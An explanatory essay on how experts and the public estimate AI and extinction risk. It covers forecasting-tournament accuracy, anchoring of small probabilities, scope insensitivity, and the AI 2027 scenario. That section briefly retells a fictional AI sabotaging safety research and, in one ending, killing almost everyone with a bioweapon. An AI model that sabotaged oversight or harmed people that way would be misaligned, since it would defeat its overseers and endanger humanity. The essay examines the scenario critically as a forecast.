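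The two sides were closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI. These figures were close partly because the list included a collapse in human wellbeing and the loss of half the population as well as extinction. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

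The sceptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The two groups seem to have chosen different base rates, and there is no agreed way to decide which past cases are comparable to AI. Some sceptics added that 1% would be a high risk, so people who disagree about the probability might still support the same precautions.

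### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. AI had progressed faster than both groups expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
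| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but they still gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. Karger had also said in September 2024 that both groups' forecasts of spending on the largest AI training run by that year would probably prove too low. Superforecasters had forecast $35 million and experts about $65 million.

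The four outcomes are closely related, because any general improvement in language models tends to raise scores on all four tests. If a single advance produced all four outcomes, the chance of them all happening could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to one event in each of 40 unrelated subjects should expect roughly one of those events to happen. If the four outcomes were instead independent, the chance of them all happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts', and the misses would be hard to attribute to bad luck.

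The results are therefore good evidence that the forecasters misjudged one technology over three years, and weak evidence of a general bias towards complacency. On climate technology they made the opposite mistake:

| In 2024 | Actual | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

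The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may have known something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, or they may just have expected more from new technology in general.

Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had lost to similar rules decades earlier. The rules had an advantage in this tournament because many questions were about unlikely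 events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat a rule that predicts no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

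The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. This does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging those risks. Karger found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made much the same short-run forecasts, so the first answers could hardly favour either group. He compared the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start. The questions due in 2030 may be more informative.

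### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The institute also asked 912 American college graduates about the same risks. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave each risk as "1 in X". The median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

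The obvious explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration from 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

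Anchoring has held up much better than many famous findings in psychology. In 2014, a project called Many Labs repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Before estimating the height of Mount Everest, for example, some participants read that it is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet. The effects were large. But anchors seem to less reliably influence what people will pay for things.

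The extinction survey did not isolate the effect of anchoring, because the researchers added the examples and changed from percentages to odds at the same time. The examples also gave people relevant information, unlike a spin of a wheel. Karger demonstrated this by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000.

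But in another version of the survey, the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the smallest one left. They may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and used whatever number on the list seemed to mean that. Percentages could push estimates up, because someone who thinks in whole percentages can't go below 1% without saying zero. When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she called herself an optimist and, in Karger's retelling, said about 15%.

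The lower answers aren't necessarily better. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a roughly 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk may be much smaller. Even so, the experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the survey's figure for extinction from all causes.

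As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect thousands of times smaller than the one on the public could exceed the eightfold gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI extinction. Karger said a colleague was testing ways of asking about small probabilities with known answers, such as causes of death, and had found in an early sample of a few hundred people that some ways produced more accurate forecasts.

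### Misjudging a chance and weighting it

Someone can know the exact probability of a disaster and still give it too much or too little weight in a decision. In a 1979 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options had the same average loss, and participants were told the odds, so they didn't have to estimate anything. People buy insurance for similar reasons.

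Tversky and Kahneman suggested a formula for this in 1992. People treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ was about 0.69 for losses in their data. If γ were 1, people would use the probabilities as stated. At 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss gets the weight of a 4.0% chance, and a 99% chance gets the weight of 94.5%. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to gambles with probabilities between 1% and 99%, so it is a poor guide to how people treat one chance in a million.

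This can't directly explain the tournament's numbers, because participants reported how likely they thought extinction was, not how much they would pay to avoid it. But the two errors can compound. If the true risk is 0.1% and an official overestimates it as 1%, then gives that 1% the weight of 4%, she will act as if the risk were 40 times what it is. A better forecast would correct her estimate, but she would still give the risk too much weight.

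People often give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn the odds from experience. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues offered some people a choice between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of 32 points. About 48% took the gamble. Other people had to learn what each option paid by pressing buttons and seeing the results, and only 20% of them took it. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, and someone who uses seven of those presses on the gamble has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the 32.

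Critics, including Craig Fox and Liat Hadar, argued that this unlucky sampling explains most of the difference. If so, people in the second group underestimated the 10% chance, rather than knowing it and giving it too little weight. An engineer who has seen only safe shuttle flights could make the same mistake.

No one alive has seen humanity go extinct, and that would be true whether the risk this century was 0.01% or 10%. Morris writes that people mostly ignore very unlikely events but overweight them when asked to think about them. On that view, four months of discussing extinction could have made the tournament's participants too worried, while people who never think about the subject are not worried enough. The tournament can't test this because no comparison group made the same forecasts without the discussion.

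### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave median probabilities that AI would cause one under two assumptions about progress by 2030:

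| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

An overall forecast for 2100 would presumably fall between 2% and 10%, below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The forecasts came from different people, and many of the 2022 experts had ties to effective altruism, so that group may have been unusually worried to begin with. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that experts have become less worried since the tournament despite AI's unexpectedly fast progress.

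The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%, while the public said 35%. The typical superforecaster therefore gave a low estimate of extinction despite thinking that AI would probably cause serious harm.

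## What people would pay to save seabirds, and how they rank extinction

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated how likely various catastrophes were. Deciding how much effort to put into preventing one also requires judging how bad it would be, and people can get that wrong too. One such error, scope insensitivity, is the tendency to place about the same value on preventing a harm whether it is large or small. The best-known example comes from a survey about birds, funded by an oil company.

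### 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds

In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to claim damages on behalf of people who would never visit the coast but cared about its wildlife. Officials would probably estimate those damages by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something nobody sells. Exxon hired economists to test the method, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports their results.

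The survey was about migratory waterfowl that died after landing on ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, though retellings often mention seabirds. The respondents were 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta in 1991. They read that wire nets over the ponds would save the birds, then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay for the nets each year through higher prices. The questionnaires differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

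| Birds saved per year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

These figures leave out 29% of the answers, mostly from people who named no amount or who objected to the question. The remaining answers varied a lot, so the real difference between the smallest and largest versions could plausibly be anywhere from −$21 to +$37. But even an extra $37 would be less than 50% more money for a hundred times as many birds. In a companion survey, shoppers who named their own figure offered, if anything, more to limit the damage from small oil spills than from all oil spills.

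The result suited Exxon, which had an interest in discrediting the method. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, writes in the 2010 edition that the company did not influence how they ran the studies. William Desvousges, who led the work, says he had expected the survey to pass the test.

### Why the answers hardly changed

Desvousges and colleagues say that their study does not determine the cause. In 1999, Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade suggested that people put a value on a prototype, or typical example. Whether the number is 2,000 birds or 200,000, the question brings to mind the same image of an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and people offer an amount that reflects how bad the image makes them feel.

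Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had offered another explanation in 1992, that people are buying moral satisfaction. Giving $25 to a good cause feels about equally good whatever number is in the leaflet. As evidence, they had one group rate how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, and another group say how much they would pay. The two groups ranked the causes in much the same order. However, we would expect this even if people were paying for the results, because it is more satisfying to contribute to something one thinks is valuable.

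The survey's design may also partly explain the result. Depending on the version, respondents read that the dying birds made up "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the waterfowl that migrate through the region. Anyone who paid more attention to the percentage than to the number of birds would have seen a small problem in every version. When the economists tested early drafts, they also found that many people were guessing what a programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them. They changed the wording, but anyone who still answered this way would have had little reason to give a higher figure for more birds, since the nets were the same.

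Each shopper also saw only one number, and few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of dead waterfowl. Boyle points out that this is harder than choosing in a shop, where people can compare a small packet with a large one.

### One victim and many

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that something similar happens with human lives, with people feeling less about each victim as the number of victims grows. He calls this psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve funding. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000.

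People who cared only about the number of lives saved would have required 9,000 in both cases, while people who cared only about the proportion would have required 60% of the victims both times, or 174,000 for the deadlier disease. Their actual answer for the deadlier disease fell between the two, so they took the number of lives into account but gave each life less weight when more people were dying.

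Slovic later made the stronger claim that people may care less about many victims than about one. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, participants who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

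This stronger claim has not held up well. A 2016 meta-analysis found that identifying a victim had only a very small effect on how much people helped (a correlation of 0.05). Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated parts of the Rokia study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Feldman's group also failed to reproduce a well-known finding that people would give more to save one sick child than a group of eight. The Rokia replication used imaginary donations, so it is not a perfect test of the original. But its result fits the idea that people mostly ignore the number of victims, because they would then give about as much for one child as for millions. The evidence for scope insensitivity is better than the evidence that people respond more strongly to one victim than to many.

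### How much more is enough?

Economists who use contingent valuation reply that the bird survey is unusual. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997), Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on a survey for the State of Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, disputes the claim that people are inherently unresponsive to how much they are getting. Of 22 studies he reviewed around that time, four found no sensitivity to scope and two had mixed results. In the other 16, people would pay more for a larger amount of what was offered.

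Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) point out in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* that the standard test checks only whether the difference in payments is statistically significant, not whether it is large enough. If 5,000 people had answered each version of the bird survey and given the same averages, the $8 difference between the average payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds would have been significant. The survey would have passed the test even though people were offering only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

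It is hard to say how much more people should be willing to pay to save more birds. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to pay $8,000 to save 200,000, because it has other bills. The first few thousand birds may also matter more than the next few thousand if they keep a species alive. Desvousges, Mathews and Train found that the vast majority of studies do not show whether willingness to pay rose enough. They criticised one study because the difference it found, though significant, was too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who wrote that study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misinterpreted their work.

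One way round the problem is to check whether the amounts people would pay for the parts add up to what they would pay for the whole. Suppose one group would pay $60 for cleaner rivers, and a second group, who know that the rivers will be cleaned anyway, would pay $40 for cleaner lakes. A third group should then pay about $100 for both. This test allows for people caring less about each further improvement. In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015), people's answers failed the test. But the economist John Whitehead reanalysed the data in three other ways, and in two of them he found no significant difference between the whole and the sum of its parts. The two sides were still arguing about each other's mistakes when Whitehead (2024) wrote a further reply, which connects the dispute to the larger one over damage claims.

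People usually respond to the size of a harm when a survey makes that size clear, but nobody has shown that they generally respond enough.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

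Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his expectation in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

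Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
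| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages are the shares of people who found extinction uniquely bad. They exclude people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, but counting everyone in the British sample gives a similar pattern (19% for the original, 39% with the reminder and 67% for the happy future). The increase for sterilisation in the United States was the only change that may have been due to chance.

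Parfit was right about what most people would say, but their answer isn't strictly scope insensitivity, because someone who counts deaths carefully would give it too. With about eight billion people alive, the first 80% is 6.4 billion deaths and the last 20% is 1.6 billion, so the first difference is four times as large. Someone who counts this way leaves out the people who would have lived later. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times the present population.

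Whether leaving these people out is a mistake depends on whether it is bad if happy people never come to exist. Some philosophers think it is a great loss, while others think it harms nobody. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

The reminder is the best evidence that many people had not thought about the future, because it gave them little new information. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for. The happy future is weaker evidence of a bias, because extinction really would be a greater loss if the alternative were utopia. The researchers also questioned 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction or similar disasters the most important cause. Of those who gave the usual ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

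### How likely would extinction have to be?

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys on how the public weighs the badness of extinction against its probability. The median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15% for this century. But they thought the chance would have to reach 30% and 40% respectively before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority.

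To try to make the size of the loss clearer, the researchers first asked some Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to be the highest priority. When these people answered the same question about human extinction, their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% for people who had not considered the city. But they gave preventing extinction no higher priority relative to causes such as healthcare and education than people who had not considered the city did.

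Another group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. This didn't change their priorities either, but it unintentionally lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

The answers also depended on whether people had to compare extinction with other issues. In one survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a different group ranked eight issues, reducing this risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. That ranking may be reasonable, since people may think they owe more to those suffering now, or doubt that anyone knows how to prevent extinction. Coleman and colleagues found that most people thought the risk could be reduced, but did not ask in detail by how much.

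### Importance and probability

Scope insensitivity distorts how much a loss matters to people, not how likely they think it is. Suppose a flood has a 10% chance of killing a million people, and a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing a billion. On average, that is 100,000 deaths from the flood and 10 million from the pandemic. Someone who feels that the two disasters would be equally bad will treat the flood as ten times as important, although she has both probabilities right. (People can also misweigh small probabilities, and vivid examples can distort the probabilities themselves, but those are separate errors.)

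Someone can therefore have a severe form of this bias and still make perfectly calibrated forecasts, so pointing it out gives no reason to raise or lower her estimate of the chance of extinction. The bias affects forecasts only indirectly, by influencing what people study. If governments and donors care only slightly more about a disaster that could kill billions than about one that could kill thousands, they will fund too little research on the larger one, and forecasters will have less evidence. The forecasters' estimates could then be too high or too low.

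When people act on risks, the bias tends to make them complacent about the largest losses. Schubert and colleagues suggest that failing to see extinction as uniquely bad could partly explain why the world spends so little on preventing it. But a country that fully understood the stakes might still spend too little, because it would pay the whole cost of its efforts and share the benefit with everyone else.

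## AI 2027: a detailed story as a forecast

The surveys on human extinction measured how bad or how likely people thought it would be, but covered little about how it might happen. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project, describes one way in detail. Four researchers wrote it, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging.

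The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI to speed up its own research. In early 2027, the AI is close to taking over the company's programming, and China steals it. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at every mental task. Staff see signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design that works.

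### How likely the authors thought it was

Despite the title, the authors thought the events in the story would probably take longer. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but the most likely year can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 17% chance and 2029 a 13% chance, and spreads the other 50% over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives an 80% chance to later years, and her median is the end of 2029.

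When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). That paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance that things would go at least that fast.

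That figure covers only the speed. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team also had to fill in many details they thought unlikely. He recalls giving the AI's specific goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If those goals are independent of the speed, the chance of getting both right is only 2% to 4%, before counting the theft, the vote or the weapon.

A story made up of only the most likely events would be unrealistic in another way. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A cautious author would always leave it out because it probably won't happen in any given month, but it has a 52% chance (1 − 0.97²⁴) of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises.

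### How the story has held up

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and put progress at about 65% of the story's pace. The AI Futures Project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

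The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which the authors considered less important.

An article on Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. AI 2027's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken their prediction. One of their worst scores, 17%, was for how much AI tools speed up AI research. They attribute this mainly to having overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. The developers in METR's study similarly overestimated how much time AI saved them.

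The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast again in August. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The project had also dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up.

In the story, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive after 49 months, in mid-2029, and at 75% it would arrive after 43 months, in late 2028. These dates assume events follow the same path at a steady fraction of the speed. In February, the authors expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved their own calculation to mid-2030.

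Grading a story by how quickly its events are coming true can make every miss look like a delay. Tetlock's experts made a similar excuse when they said the event they had predicted was still on its way. But the authors also admit other kinds of misses. They had expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, and as far as they could tell, it had not. They had also imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of each other.

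So far, AI 2027 has predicted progress slightly too early. The years graded so far were also the easiest to predict. AI 2027 warned that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and both of its endings come after that.

Since August 2026, the AI 2027 team has forecast when AI would reach each milestone if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts may be harder to grade than the earlier ones, because if governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

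### Linda and the invasion of Poland

A combination of events can never be more likely than any one of them alone, and the mistake of judging it more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1983, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. When 142 students chose between "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", 85% said the second was more probable, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

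Tversky and Kahneman also tested professionals. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work, estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Some considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Others considered a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

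Gigerenzer and others object that the Linda problem is misleading because "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and people may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that about nine in ten people made the error when they ranked the statements by probability, but only about two in ten did when they estimated how many of 100 people like Linda each statement would fit. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found fewer errors when they asked about numbers of people.

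But misunderstood words can't explain all of the errors. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Even when they could win $25, most chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so must be less likely.

In 2001, Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments to settle the dispute and still found errors in some versions that used frequencies. Gilad Feldman's group repeated that work with 1,032 people in 2021 and found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James. The effect therefore seems to depend on the description.

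The complaint about wording applies less to the Istanbul analysts, because none of them saw both statements. But that design does not show which group was wrong. The analysts who considered only the break may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, they underestimated the chance of a break, and the other group may not have overestimated anything.

### Multiplying the steps

The usual way to correct for a story's persuasiveness is to multiply the probabilities of its steps. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Many readers would still find such a story convincing, because no single step seems unlikely.

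This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in a forecast about AI they usually aren't. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI research is easy, which gives each step a 95% chance, and a 30% chance that it is hard, which gives each step a 45% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45), but the chance that all ten happen rises to about 42%.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination for president, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked at the start, and should get better than even odds at the sixth. Multiplying probabilities works only if each one is estimated as if all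 the earlier steps had already happened.

### Many ways for something to happen

People also tend to underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. In a 1973 study by Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose which of several gambles to bet on, and most ranked three of them in reverse order of their chances of winning. They most preferred drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. Next was drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, and last was drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

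Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers an explanation. People judge a description of an event by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which the theory calls its support, s. They compare A with the alternative B as if

P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Suppose "a breakdown in relations" has a support of 2 and everything else has a support of 8, so people give a breakdown a 20% chance. If someone then describes three ways it could happen, each with a support of 1, the total support for a breakdown rises to 3 and the estimate rises to 27%, even though only the description has changed.

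In a 1995 study, doctors read about a woman with abdominal pain. One group saw a list of two diagnoses and gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. Another group saw the same list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The two figures should have matched, because they covered the same possibilities. People who overlooked the missing branches of a car's fault tree made the same kind of mistake.

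The full story in AI 2027 can be very unlikely even if its general conclusion is not. If there were 20 independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and each had a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 33%. Showing that one of them is improbable would hardly change the total. But spelling out more ways can also lead people to estimate too high a total, as it did with Tetlock's experts.

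### Does the detail mislead people or expose mistakes?

The Istanbul experiment gives good reason to worry that the detail in AI 2027 will mislead its readers. The theft of the AI makes the race with China more believable, and the race explains why nobody slows down, so each added detail can make the story more convincing while making it less likely. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which was part of the format's appeal for reaching a wide audience. The authors also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

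Some readers took the story too literally. Several newspapers wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, and the AI Futures Project complained about this. Some also compared the year the authors had first considered most likely with their newer median forecasts, which exaggerated how much they had changed their minds.

The authors reply that vague forecasts hide mistakes, and Kokotajlo's earlier forecast supports them. In 2021, he wrote a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026 that predicted $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten also lists errors that a vaguer forecast would have hidden. The export limits came in 2022, not in 2024 as he predicted, and an expected wave of AI propaganda did not appear. But the story is famous partly because it did well, and few people remember the scenarios that failed.

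The authors also invited criticism. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they offered $100 for each error anyone found and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Critics, including the blogger titotal, found real problems in the calculations behind the dates. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of such corrections. The authors had also shared an incorrect graph. Progress in METR's time horizon was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

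Most of this benefit came from publishing the numbers and calculations, which didn't require characters or a plot. But writing the story did teach the authors at least one thing. Lifland says they tried to write a happy ending in which the world slows AI down long enough to make it safe, and couldn't find a version that seemed politically realistic. That may be a useful discovery, or it may only reflect the limits of what four researchers could imagine. More rival scenarios would help show which is true, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote.

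An unlikely scenario can still be worth preparing for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends using AI forecasts the way defence planners use a possible war over Taiwan, to test whether anyone has a plan. Readers who use AI 2027 this way don't need to believe its dates. Those who want a probability would do better to look at its authors' forecasts than to judge by how convincing the story feels.

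### When people follow one another

A persuasive story can also spread because people see others taking it seriously. Following other people's judgments instead of one's own evidence is called herding, and it can happen even when everyone is sensible. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how herding can start an information cascade.

Suppose several forecasters take turns predicting whether a technology will arrive "soon" or "late", which are equally likely at the start. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, and hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Dina goes first and says "soon", so the others know her evidence pointed that way. Emil's evidence also points to "soon", and he says so. Farah's evidence points to "late", but she has heard two people whose evidence pointed to "soon".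 The odds on "soon" are therefore 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, so she says "soon" too.

Farah would have said "soon" whatever her evidence was, so the next person learns nothing from her answer. That person is therefore in the same position as Farah and also says "soon", as does everyone after them. If Emil's evidence had disagreed with Dina's, the odds would have been even. Assuming he then went with his own evidence, his answer and Dina's would have cancelled out, and Farah would have had only her own evidence to go on.

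Two people in a row have a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong. If they disagree, the process restarts. A cascade is therefore wrong one time in five, however many people join it. If 101 forecasters instead wrote down their answers independently, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

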